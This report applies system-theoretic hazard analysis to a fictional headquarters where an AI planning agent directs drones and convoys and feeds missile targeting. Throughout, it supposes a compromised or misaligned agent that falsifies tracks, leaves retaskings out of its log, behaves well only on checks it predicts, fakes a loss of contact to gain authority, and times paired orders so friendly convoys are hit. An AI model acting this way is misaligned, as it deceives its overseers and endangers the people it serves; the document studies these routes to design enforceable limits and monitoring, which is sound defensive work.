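| Dynamic connectivity | Links fail and return | Jamming cuts off four drones |

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these nine dynamics in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems in use. The sample does not represent aerospace systems in general, as the researchers acknowledge, but it does show that designers are planning for all nine.

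*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024), a doctoral thesis at MIT, turned the framework into an extension called STPA-Teaming. It searches for combinations of control actions that are unsafe together, and considers four problems with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. The unwatched road is a gap. An overlap occurs if the staff send a drone north while the agent sends it south. A transfer can go wrong if the staff take the drone back and a delayed order from the agent then moves it again.

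*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA review, describes a mismatch that arises when one party is allowed to act but another is responsible for the outcome. In the example, the agent chooses convoy routes and the commander answers for the convoys, so the commander has to monitor the agent. The review also describes a simulated delivery service with 60 drone flights in a day and one failing battery. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and as workload rose, checks were delayed until they came too late to help. A commander's right to overrule the agent may therefore help least on the busiest days.

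### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

The number of cases grows quickly as controllers and control actions are added. With two controllers and two control actions, each controller can give or withhold each action, which makes 2⁴ = 16 cases. Kopeikin and colleagues add eight more for timing, such as one controller starting an action before the other has ended a different one. For *n* controllers that share *m* actions, there are 2ⁿᵐ give-or-withhold cases. The staff and the agent can each redirect any of 22 units, so even with one possible order per unit there would be 2⁴⁴ such cases, or about 17.6 trillion.

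Kopeikin's algorithm uses abstraction to limit the number of combinations and automates part of the work. In outline, the analyst lists combinations at a coarse level, refines them, discards some and ranks the rest. In the example, treating all the drones as one receiver and all the convoys as another brings the count back to 16. Most of these cases need little attention. The case in which nobody directs the drones needs more, because the danger depends on which drone is missing from which road.

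Abstraction can hide the combinations the analyst wants to find. For example, "the drones are watching the roads" may be true of the group even though no drone is watching the one road with a convoy on it. The nine dynamics partly remedy this, because the analyst can use them to decide where to look more closely.

Kopeikin tried the technique on a crewed aircraft whose pilot shares mission tasks with drones. The analysis found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Neogi and colleagues attribute this to the refinement, in which matching unsafe combinations to the nine dynamics exposed some that a coarser analysis would have merged with others.

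This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Kopeikin invented the technique, and, as with the model ship, some of the new findings may have come from looking a second time. A better test would give two teams the same system and the same number of days, with only one team using the extension. Bishop (2024) also used STPA-Teaming to find coordination flaws, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, though Leveson supervised both theses. The problems themselves are real. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, which uses a related extension, reports unclear roles and misaligned intent between operators and drones in a Norwegian defence certification programme.

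### Delegations that change during an operation

A single drawing shows one fixed division of powers, but armed forces often plan for that division to change. For more than 45 years, US Air Force doctrine called for "centralized control, decentralized execution". In 2021 this became "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023) explains that the new wording separates the authorities of command from the function of control. In an example from an NDU Press article (2014), radar aircraft such as the AWACS could take over some of an air operations center's control activities if the center is out of contact for a set period, while the commander keeps command authority. On a control structure, the arrows for directing aircraft would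 move to a new box, but the arrow for setting the mission would stay in place.

Some delegations depend on conditions set in advance. *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen* (Blice and Walker, 2025) describes an Air Force maintenance group in Hawaii whose commander issued a directive listing the decisions maintainers could make in specific conditions.

One way to model such changes is to draw a separate control structure for each arrangement and treat the switch between them as a control action. The analyst then asks who can make the switch, what information they need and how everyone else finds out. Each controller's process model also needs an entry for who is currently in charge of a unit. Three independent powers that can each be on or off produce eight arrangements. These may differ by only a link or two, so it is usually enough to draw the normal one and list the differences.

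Software can keep track of some of this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) represents delegations to AI agents as a graph that can change while the system runs. Some delegations hold only under certain conditions, some limit how many times an agent can pass a power on, and some need approval from several people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for continuous checks on permissions and automatic revocation. Both would help keep the agent's permissions in line with its authority. But a convoy crew cannot see the graph, and may keep following the agent's last order after the commander has withdrawn the agent's power to give orders.

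Conditional delegation also gives some power to whoever reports that the condition has arisen. Suppose standing orders let the agent send convoys outside the sector once the staff have been out of contact for fifteen minutes. If the agent itself reports the loss of contact, a compromised agent could gain the extra power with a false report. The drawing should therefore show who determines that the fifteen minutes have passed. If the convoy crews time the silence on their own radios, the agent will find a loss of contact harder to fake.

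## Finding unsafe commands and what would cause them

After drawing the control structure, the analyst asks when each command would be dangerous. For example, sending a drone north is routine unless a convoy in the south is relying on it. An unsafe control action is therefore a command in a particular context, and the third step of STPA is mostly a search for the contexts that make commands dangerous. In the fourth step, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

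The analyst tests every command in four ways, asking whether a hazard could follow if the controller:

- withholds the command
- gives it
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long

The last test applies only to commands that continue over time, such as pressing a brake.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems and notes that analysts ignore both causes and existing safeguards at this stage. The analyst records an unsafe action even if a staff officer objects that the software would never send such an order or that somebody would stop it. The analyst examines the safeguards later.

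### The "fire enable" command

Pereira and colleagues explain the four tests with a fictional interceptor that destroys incoming missiles by hitting them. Its fire control software sends a "fire enable" command to the launch station, which rejects all launch orders until this command arrives. The hazard is an accidental launch. The table summarises their worksheet.

| Test | Effect on the risk of an accidental launch |
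|---|---|
| Missing | None, because the station cannot launch |
| Given wrongly | The station accepts launch orders, so a further mistaken order could cause a launch |
| Mistimed | If late, none. If early, the station is open to mistaken launch orders for longer. If out of order with "fire disable", the station may stay enabled when nobody intends it |
| Stopped too soon | Does not apply, because the command is a single message |

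The worksheet lists no hazard for a missing command only because it covers a single hazard. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that a missing command could matter for the mission. For a city under attack, an interceptor that never launches may be the worst outcome. The example network lists mission failure as loss L-2, so its analyst could not leave the cell for a missing command empty.

In 2006 the fourth test covered only commands that stop too soon. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reports that "applied too long" was added to the method in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed. This is a reason to be slightly wary of claims that the list of tests is complete.

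Pereira and colleagues next ask how the software could wrongly send "fire enable". The software sends this command when an operator enters "weapons free", which gives permission to fire, as long as the system has at least one active track. Operators choose what makes a track inactive: a period without radar contact, the passing of the predicted impact time, or a confirmed interception. But they can switch off all three options, and then every track stays active indefinitely. An operator who entered "weapons free" by mistake would then enable the launch station immediately, even with no threat in the sky.

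The other cause arises during periodic tests, when crews use a simulator in place of the interceptor. The launch station reports whether any live interceptors are connected to it, and the fire control computer warns the operator when this changes. But the report takes a moment to arrive, and before it does, a command meant for the test could reach a live launch station.

No component fails in either case. An attacker could also cause the first by using an ordinary operator's login to switch off the three options, without needing to alter any code.

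Pereira and colleagues see an advantage in knowing when the analysis is finished, which is when every control action has been put through the tests. With a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to a failure, analysts rely on experience to decide when to stop. But a finished analysis can still be incomplete, because it covers only the commands someone thought to include. Pereira and colleagues partly addressed this by including blank entries in their worksheets to prompt analysts to look for missing commands between each pair of components.

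### A formula for unsafe actions

Thomas writes an unsafe control action as four items: the source controller (SC), the type (T), the control action (CA) and the context (Co). The type is either "provided" or "not provided". For a train, the four items might be the door controller, "provided", "open the doors" and "the train is moving".

An analyst can describe the timing of an unsafe command through its context. For example, "the space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on" is more useful to an engineer than "the arm captures the vehicle too early" because it specifies what to prevent.

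A context is a set of variables, each with a value. If the variables have k₁, k₂, … kₙ possible values, there are k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ contexts. There are twice as many candidate unsafe actions, because the controller can give or withhold the command in each context.

The variables come from the hazards. Suppose the planning agent in the example network is about to retask a drone that is watching a road. Hazard H-2 concerns units without protection or warning, so the first two variables are whether a convoy is on the road and whether another drone is watching the road. Hazard H-3 concerns units outside their limits, so the third is whether the new task would take the drone outside its limits. Three yes/no variables give 2³ = 8 contexts.

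| Row | Is a convoy on the road? | Is another drone watching the road? | Is the new task outside the limits? | Hazard if the agent retasks the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | None |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | H-3 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | None |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | H-3 |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | H-2 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | H-2, H-3 |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | H-3 |

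Five of the eight rows are unsafe, and one rule covers them all: the agent must not retask the drone if the new task is outside the limits, or if a convoy is on the road and no other drone is watching it. Rows often merge like this. Thomas's table for opening train doors also has three yes/no variables, but it has only five rows because the train's position at the platform doesn't matter if the train is moving or there is an emergency.

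Software can generate the combinations, so engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. One drone has 16 candidates here. Thomas allows the destination to be added as a further item when a controller can send the same command to several units, which would make 192 candidates for 12 drones. Because the drones are alike, one table is enough.

The same approach can produce rules for the controller. Let HP be true when giving the command in a certain context leads to a hazard, and HNP be true when withholding it does. Let R be true when the controller must give the command. A safe rule then has to satisfy two conditions:

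- HP ⇒ not R
- HNP ⇒ R

If providing a command (HP) and not providing it (HNP) are both hazardous in the same context, no rule for issuing that command is safe there. Thomas's example is a fire on a moving train, where opening the doors could injure passengers and keeping the doors shut could trap them. The designers could address this by giving passengers a way into the next carriage and having the train brake automatically.

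The example network has a similar conflict when a single drone is watching one convoy and a second convoy enters an unwatched road. Moving the drone exposes the first convoy, and leaving it in place exposes the second. No instruction to the agent can solve this, so someone has to hold back one of the convoys.

Thomas acknowledges that the analyst still has to think of the right variables. The drone table omits fuel, for instance, so row 1 counts as safe even if the drone would run out of fuel on its new task and be unavailable for the next convoy.

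The table also shows what the controller needs to know, since its process model must contain at least the variables in the table. This is a useful design check for an honest agent, but a compromised agent could use the same information to tell which rows would do harm. Someone else in the headquarters should therefore have this information too, from a source other than the agent.

### Twelve cells for the planning agent

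The agent has two control actions, retasking drones and rerouting convoys. It also nominates strike targets, which the example treats as a third control action because nominations may work like orders. All three stay in force until the agent changes or withdraws them, so the duration test applies along with the other three tests. Applying four tests to each control action gives 12 cells to examine. The table gives one unsafe action for each of the three.

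| Control action | Test | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retask a drone | Given | The agent retasks a drone while a convoy is on the road it is watching and no other drone is watching that road | H-2 |
| Reroute a convoy | Withheld | The agent does not reroute a convoy when enemy forces hold the road ahead | H-2 |
| Nominate a target | Kept up too long | The agent keeps a nomination open after the enemy has left a building and civilians have returned to it | H-1 |

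Each context describes the actual situation, regardless of what the agent believes. If the agent fails to reroute a convoy, the context is that an ambush lies ahead. The agent's belief that the road is clear is a possible cause, so it belongs in the next step. Including that belief in the context would exclude the case where the agent knows about the ambush and lets the convoy drive into it.

The missile launchers do not appear in the table because the agent cannot command them. The fires cell commands them with three control actions (aim, fire and cease fire), which add another 12 table cells. In one of these, the fires cell orders a launcher to fire at a position while a friendly convoy is there, which is hazard H-1. The agent can cause this by sending a false track.

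Thomas suggests applying the four tests to feedback as well as commands, and they work equally well for tracks. The agent might omit the convoy from the picture or label it as an enemy column. It might report an enemy position late, after the enemy has left and the convoy has arrived. Or it might keep an old track active for too long. In the last two cases the track was accurate when the agent first made it, so someone checking the original image would find nothing wrong.

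### Working back to causes

After listing the unsafe actions, the analyst builds loss scenarios, which explain how each could come about. Carlucci and colleagues describe two broad categories, those in which a controller issues an unsafe command and those in which it issues a safe command that the receiver does not get properly or does not carry out.

The most common explanation for an unsafe command is a wrong process model. An analyst can use the context table to find which false beliefs are dangerous. A train door controller that wrongly believes the train is at a platform may open the doors above the track, whereas the opposite mistake may do no harm. For the drone, the agent's dangerous mistakes are believing that the road is empty when a convoy is on it, or that another drone is watching when none is. The reverse errors only keep the drone where it is, though another convoy may need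 it more. When a convoy stops reporting, the agent should therefore assume it is still on the road, just as Thomas suggests that a door controller with no sensor signal should assume the train is not at a platform.

A controller with accurate beliefs can still have a flawed decision rule. A rule might release the drone once the convoy is within five kilometres of its destination, although an ambush could still happen within that distance. Missing feedback is a third cause and often explains a wrong process model. The last common cause is that nobody carries out the command. The staff may order the drone back, but jamming may block the order.

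A good scenario explains how such causes combine. Suppose a convoy stops to change a wheel, and its next position report is not due for 25 minutes. The agent assumes the convoy is still driving at its usual speed, concludes that it has left the road and sends the drone elsewhere. The radio, the drone and the software are all working as their designers intended. An analyst who listed only "delayed position report" might have asked for a better radio, but the agent needed a message saying that the convoy had stopped.

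### Adding deliberate causes

In STPA-Sec, analysts also ask whether someone could bring about each accidental cause on purpose, for instance by forging, altering, delaying or blocking a message. The table does this for the unsafe action of moving the only drone off a convoy's road, with a separate column for an agent whose own aims have diverged.

| Cause | By accident | Through an attacker | Through the agent's own aims |
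|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong process model | The agent assumes that a stopped convoy has moved on | The attacker forges an arrival report | The staff believe that the agent is protecting the convoy |
| Flawed decision rule | The rule releases drones too soon | The attacker plants an instruction to put another task first | The agent has learned to value finding targets over protecting convoys |
| Missing feedback | A hill blocks the convoy's radio | The attacker jams the radio | The agent leaves the retasking out of its log |
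| Command not carried out | The staff's order to return the drone arrives too late | The attacker blocks the order | The agent retasks the drone again after the staff send it back |

In the last column, the staff's process model of the agent is wrong, though the agent's own model of the road may be entirely accurate.

The analyst has to be inventive to fill in the attacker column. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) argues that STPA-Sec gives little guidance on deliberate causes because its prompts come from safety work. The paper's extension, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a diagram of the functions that process data, such as encrypting or sending a message. The analyst asks what happens if a function doesn't run, runs in a harmful way or takes too long, and then looks for causes in the function itself,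 its inputs, the way other software calls it, its computing resources and its links.

STPA-Sec and a data-flow version of it were both tried on a phone app that unlocks a car. STPA-Sec produced the scenario "smartphone's software is modified maliciously". The data-flow version split this into three scenarios that a programmer would find more useful: the phone skips the encryption but reports success, an attacker swaps in a forged key, or an attacker alters the encryption algorithm. One data-flow scenario could also affect several commands, since registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same functions.

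The comparison is only a toy example, as they say, and the same team did both analyses. In the example network, the extension would probably find the kind of leak that STPA-Sec can overlook. It is less suited to analysing a compromised agent, because it largely ignores what the data mean to the people using them. For example, a false track can be correctly encrypted and arrive on time from the right sender. The analyst might well note, however, that someone could tamper with the function that labels tracks.

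### Causes specific to AI

Barrett and colleagues listed causes that arise from the nature of AI. In their model, people are the controllers, and the AI is part of what they control. Some of the causes affect people's decisions. People may be unwilling to shut down an AI they have come to depend on, or too slow to keep up with it. They may also relax restrictions after a period in which only luck prevented accidents.

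Other causes give people a wrong process model of the AI. Its training may have rewarded something slightly different from what its designers wanted. It may have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, or it may be more or less capable than its controllers think. The AI may also ignore commands or falsify feedback. In one scenario, it manipulates the authentication system so that it can treat its rightful controller as an impostor.

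Barrett and colleagues applied the list to a hypothetical intelligence agency, where an AI agent reads the chats of suspected terrorists and flags any in which they seem to be planning a bombing. Human controllers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. The hazard is a bomb threat that nobody identifies. In one scenario, the agent's developers trained it to value privacy, so it doesn't flag chats if a flag would identify the people in them. In another, the agent can predict which chats the controllers will sample and behaves well only on those, so the controllers think it is working and do not correct it.

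The planning agent could do something similar if the staff judged it by the log it sends them. The staff could check a random sample of the log against what convoy crews report by radio, as long as the agent could not predict which entries they would check.

In one scenario, an AI's obedience makes a military command network less safe. The controllers tell the chat agent to flag every use of a certain term. The agent learns that this would give the staff too many false alarms, so it stops flagging the term. The controllers notice and force it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. The unsafe control action in this case comes from the controllers, not the agent. A headquarters might still prefer an obedient agent, since officers could find it hard to distinguish helpful from harmful disobedience in time.

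The team found their list easy to apply, but they applied it to a case they had invented. They left out AI systems that act as controllers, interactions among several AI agents, and malevolent people. The planning agent is a controller, so the list suits the link between the staff and the agent better than the links below it. The list covers an agent whose own aims have diverged, but not one that an attacker steers.

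Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, classify the failures of AI assistants without using STPA. They describe their example as a command and control system, but it is a fictional air traffic control assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. A real incident in 2023 inspired it, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. They ask six questions about what the machine tells the person:

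- **Accuracy:** How likely is an acceptable answer?
- **Bias:** Do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** Does the same input always give the same answer?
- **Stability:** Does a small change in the input change the answer a lot?
- **Uncertainty:** Does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- **Robustness:** Does performance decline gradually at the edge of what designers planned for?

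They then trace how each failure affects what the person does. If a recommendation is incomprehensible, the controller may start to ignore the assistant (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse). A strike officer could respond to a confusing nomination either way.

These questions are useful for finding honest mistakes, but a compromised agent could do well on most of them. If it correctly labelled 999 tracks and deliberately mislabelled one, its accuracy would be 99.9%. The question about bias comes closest to detecting this, but a pattern shows up only after several bad answers, and one may be enough to destroy a convoy. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. That could reveal an officer who approves everything, whether or not the agent is compromised.

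### Does the cause matter?

The main argument for using STPA on a compromised agent is that the list of unsafe actions is the same whatever causes them. Moving the only drone off a convoy's road exposes the convoy whether the agent miscalculated, an attacker forged a report or the agent has aims of its own. A headquarters can therefore write its constraints without predicting who will attack, and officers who disagree about whether an AI could turn against its commanders can still agree on the list. The argument extends Young and Leveson's approach to an AI's own aims.

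The argument holds for the list, but less well for the remedies. An instruction to the agent never to leave a convoy unwatched may prevent honest mistakes but will not restrain a compromised agent. A check in the drones' own control software could stop the order in all three cases, as long as it gets convoy positions from the convoys rather than the agent. The analyst can write the constraint without predicting a threat, but has to assume a hostile agent when deciding who or what should enforce it.

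A compromised agent can choose the worst moment to give an unsafe order. Suppose that row 5 of the drone table, with a convoy on the road and no other drone watching, applies 1% of the time, and that an honest but faulty agent independently gives a mistaken retasking order one time in a hundred. About one order in 10,000 will then be both mistaken and dangerous in this way, whereas a compromised agent can wait until row 5 applies. STPA handles this quite well because the analyst assumes the worst case from the start, however unlikely it is. The analyst would lose this advantage by later dropping row 5 because it is rare.

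The objection about coordination is harder to answer, because the four tests examine one command at a time, and some pairs of commands are dangerous even though each command is safe on its own. The agent's 12 cells give 48 pairs from different control actions, because there are three ways to choose two of the three actions and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each choice.

Suppose one drone is watching an empty road, and the agent orders the drone away and a convoy down the road in the same second. A check on the drone order allows it under row 1 because no convoy is on the road yet. A check on the convoy order allows it because the drone is still on watch, and the convoy ends up on an unwatched road.

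If the orders came ten minutes apart, the usual analysis would catch the problem, because the drone would already have left when the agent rerouted the convoy. A well-chosen context includes the effects of earlier commands, so the analysis can catch many of the unsafe pairs of commands. For simultaneous orders, the checking software could process them one at a time and treat each approved order as if it had already taken effect.

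False information makes coordination more dangerous because the agent can create the most dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them. It could reroute a convoy onto a quiet road, send away the drone that might have photographed it, and report an enemy column at the same spot. The fires cell might then fire on its own side's trucks. The staff know where the convoy is, but no link in the control structure carries convoy positions to the fires cell.

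Checking the 48 pairs would take eight hours at ten minutes each, which is manageable. But if each command in a pair had eight contexts, there would be 48 × 8 × 8 = 3,072 cases, or 512 hours of work, although many would overlap. Treating false tracks as a fourth row would double the number of pairs to 96. These counts also leave out repeated use of one command, such as retasking drones so that they all run low on fuel at the same time.

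STPA-Teaming searches for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers, and an analyst could probably adapt it to combinations from a single controller. It may be quicker to start from a hazard, such as launchers aiming at a friendly convoy, and ask which of the agent's orders and reports would together cause it. The analyst then has to think like an attacker, which the method otherwise postpones, but still doesn't need to know who the attacker is.

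## Estimating what one agent could task, before and after limits

STPA identifies unsafe commands, but it defines no measure of how many units a compromised agent could cause to act. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), two US officers, call the method qualitative in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*. They wanted to use STPA results in the Defense Department's risk matrix, which ranks risks by severity and probability, and had to add their own measure to do so. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* likewise treats loss scenarios as input to a risk assessment. An analyst can derive a count of units from the control structure, but the count is an illustration and not part of STPA.

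The count leaves out probability. Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, argues that nobody can predict the likelihood of an accident accurately, because past records describe older systems that people used in other ways. Gregorian and Yoo give the example of Boeing, whose engineers predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures on the 787, but two batteries caught fire within 52,000 hours. An agent that chooses when to act would make such predictions even harder, so counting what it could do is safer than guessing how often it would do it.

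### Three sets of units

Let U be the set of all 36 units. The three kinds of tasking reach then become three smaller sets:

- **A (alone):** units that would carry out an order from the agent without anyone's approval
- **P (with approval):** units outside A that would act on the agent's proposal once a person approved it
- **R (through reports):** units outside A and P whose commander relies on information from the agent

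The links in the control structure show where each unit belongs.

| Set | Units | Count | Running total | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 drones, 10 convoys | 22 | 22 | 61% |
| P | 8 strike aircraft | 8 | 30 | 83% |
| R | 6 missile launchers | 6 | 36 | 100% |

The three shares are |A|/|U|, |A ∪ P|/|U| and |A ∪ P ∪ R|/|U|. Each unit counts once, in the first set it fits. Otherwise the drones would appear in both A and R, because the staff can also redirect them, relying partly on the agent's log.

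The count for R stops at people who receive the agent's output directly. Staff read the agent's log and higher command reads the staff's progress reports, so an analyst who followed every chain of reports would end up including units in other headquarters. The cut-off understates the agent's reach if the direct recipients pass on the agent's picture of the situation without checking it.

Security engineers already use a similar idea, the "blast radius", which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as what one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorisation decision. An officer's approval is such a decision, so this definition gives 22 units, the same as A. Some of the work that *SoK* (2025) reviews uses a permission graph to count every resource the agent can access.

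*Bounded Agents* has the most formal version. Each resource r gets a damage score from 0 to 1, and each agent gets a budget. The maximal blast radius is the set of permitted resources whose score still fits within what remains of the budget:

BR = {permitted r : blast(r) ≤ budget − budget already used}

The paper proves that this set cannot grow when one agent passes authority to another, which would be valuable if the planning agent handed work to assistants. But a missile launcher is not a permitted resource for the planning agent, so it would never appear in the set, whatever its score. Any other measure that follows permissions alone would also omit it.

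### Why one figure would mislead

The agent can reach all 36 units, but for 14 of them it has to get a person to act. Reporting only the total would therefore overstate the agent's power. A drone carries out the agent's order, whereas a strike officer may refuse a nomination and the fires cell may not believe a track.

An analyst could try to allow for this with weights, say 1 for a drone, 0.5 for an aircraft and 0.2 for a launcher. Nobody knows the right weights, and they would change with the officer's workload. They would also count launchers the least, although launchers could do the most damage. Even the separate counts treat a supply convoy and a missile launcher as one unit each, so a commander needs to see which units are in each set as well as how many.

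The remedies differ too. Narrower permissions would reduce A, better evidence for the officer would make approval in P a stronger check, and a second source of tracks would help with R. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's direct radius from its effective radius, defining a radius as the greatest distance between two actions in the agent's set. In its worked example, one agent's effective radius is four times its direct radius.

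### Which units belong in the count

A unit counts only if some command to it is unsafe in a context that can arise, because otherwise a compromised agent gains nothing by commanding it. Suppose the headquarters had a thirteenth drone, a spare tethered above its own camp, and the agent could order it only to report its battery level. A permissions audit would list that drone, but the reach count would exclude it.

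Deciding which contexts can arise is harder, because the analyst has to include any that the agent could create through its own earlier orders or false reports. For example, if the headquarters assigns two drones to every convoy's road, the agent could still create the context in row 5 of the drone table, a convoy on a road with no second drone watching, by sending one drone away. It could then send the other away too.

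The first count is made as if there were no checks on the orders the agent can send alone, just as an analyst using STPA lists unsafe actions without considering safeguards. A second count, made after the headquarters adds limits, should take a limit into account only if it is enforced by something the agent cannot alter.

### From unsafe actions to enforceable limits

Analysts turn unsafe actions into constraints by inverting them, as they do with hazards. In Leveson and Thomas's example, braking during a normal takeoff is unsafe, so an aircraft's automatic brakes must not brake then.

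The drone table listed a similar constraint for the planning agent, but an instruction to obey it would not restrain a compromised agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a warning in the prompt does not reduce the damage an agent could do, because the agent still has the same credentials and connections.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to derive rules that software could enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It can call three programs, known as tools, to list events, change an event and send email. In their opening case, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. Although nobody has attacked the agent, it reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

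To find such problems in advance, the analysis starts from losses, as in any STPA. A leak of private information is a loss for the user, and a late notice is a loss for the other attendees. The analysis then identifies behaviour that could cause each loss and sets requirements to prevent it. The first requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more. The second is that the agent promptly tells all other attendees about any change.

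A language model may follow requirements like these most of the time, but a program cannot check them as written. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them as specifications for tool calls. The first specification controls where information can flow. Event details must be kept from anyone not attending, information derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data its recipient is not allowed to see. The second controls the order of calls by requiring that one email to every attendee directly follow each change.

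They enforce the specifications with four kinds of rule. The last column of the table applies the same four kinds to the fictional headquarters.

| Rule | Calendar agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not flow into an email | No drone may go outside the limits set by higher command |
| Require | An email to each attendee must follow each change | A message to the fires cell with the new route must follow each convoy change |
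| Allow | The first notice to each attendee needs no confirmation | The agent may retask a few drones without asking |
| Confirm | The user must agree before an email includes private information | A staff officer must agree before a convoy changes route |

The "require" rule would close a gap in the example network, where no link carries convoy positions to the fires cell.

Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to intercept each tool call and apply the rules before the call runs. To give that software the information it needs, they would make tool providers attach labels showing what a tool can do, whether data are confidential and whether a tool's output is verified. The software could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes outside the organisation, and ask the user when a label reads "unsure". In the headquarters, the agent produces the tracks, and if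 it could also label them "verified", the labels would be worthless. The fires cell's software should therefore treat every track from the agent as unverified until another source supports it.

They checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analysis tool tries every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, the tool quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

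This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent able to do its job. However, the search covered only the given tools and a limited number of steps, in a model rather than working software. Doshi and colleagues demonstrated their work on a calendar agent and have not yet built the program that would intercept the calls. They suggest that agents in safety-critical settings may warrant very limited autonomy or none.

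*Bounded Agents* comes closer to testing enforcement, because it implements the checks and runs them against attacks on simulated office tasks. The test assumes that the model is already compromised, so the test software inserts the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call. On one benchmark, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the checks and in none with them. A check that each action fits the declared task cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Some harmful actions still pass this check because they look like part of the job, as a bad convoy route would.

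The same system can forbid combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an outside email. A headquarters could use such a rule to block the dangerous pair of orders that sends a drone away from a road and a convoy onto it. But the rules apply to types of action, and a ban on combining "retask a drone" with "reroute a convoy" would be far too broad, so the types would have to distinguish one road from another.

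Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same defence, blocking the action, whether the AI company's coding agent is overeager, mistaken, misled by planted instructions or pursuing its own goals.

### Counting again

Suppose the headquarters now enforces two limits. A staff officer must confirm every convoy change, and the agent may retask at most two drones in each ten-minute window, with the first window starting at minute 0.

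| Set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (alone) | 22 units (61%) | 12 units (33%) |
| P (with approval) | 8 units | 18 units |
| R (through reports) | 6 units | 6 units |
| A and P together | 30 units (83%) | 30 units (83%) |
| All three | 36 units (100%) | 36 units (100%) |

The ten convoys have moved from A to P, so the last two rows are unchanged. A headquarters that tracked only the total would conclude that the confirmation rule had no effect.

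The drones stay in A because the agent can still retask all of them eventually. For a limit on speed, the useful figure is how many drones the agent could retask before somebody stops it. If it may retask k drones in each window of T minutes and somebody stops it at minute t, that number is:

D(t) = min(12, k × ⌈t/T⌉)

The brackets mean "round up". Here k is 2 and T is 10.

| Minute at which somebody stops the agent | Windows used | Drones retasked |
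|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 |
| 45 | 5 | 10 |
| 60 | 6 | 12 |

Without the limit, the agent could retask all twelve drones at once. The limit allows it to retask two drones in each ten-minute window. A new window opens at minute 30, so stopping the agent at minute 31 instead of minute 30 could let it retask two more drones. It can reach the twelfth drone soon after minute 50, when the sixth window opens.

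The time t runs until someone withdraws the agent's power, not just until someone becomes suspicious. If the staff take 20 minutes to notice a problem and another 10 to agree on what to do, t is 30 minutes. They can also use the formula to find how quickly they must act to keep losses within a chosen limit. To lose no more than four drones, they must detect and stop a compromised agent within 20 minutes, which they could practise in an exercise.

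The formula assumes that the first bad order comes as a window opens. With fixed windows, an agent that started at minute 9 could retask two drones then and two more at minute 10. By minute 39, after the same 30 minutes of misbehaviour, it could have retasked eight drones instead of six. A rolling limit of two drones in any ten minutes would prevent this.

A more serious weakness is that a single order may be enough to cause harm. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent one high-impact action. Retasking just two drones could leave two convoys unwatched if no other drones were watching them. The headquarters would want to enforce the rule about unwatched roads as well. Even then, the drones would stay in A, because the agent could still retask them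 so that they all ran low on fuel at the same time.

Neither limit affects the launchers, because the agent reaches them through the track feed and sends them no orders. A second source could help. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a US bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment. In the example network, however, the drones send their images to the agent, so a human analyst who looked at images the agent had selected would share the agent's view of the battlefield. The launchers would leave R only if the second source bypassed the agent and the fires cell refused to fire when that source contradicted the agent.

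### What the limits cost in speed

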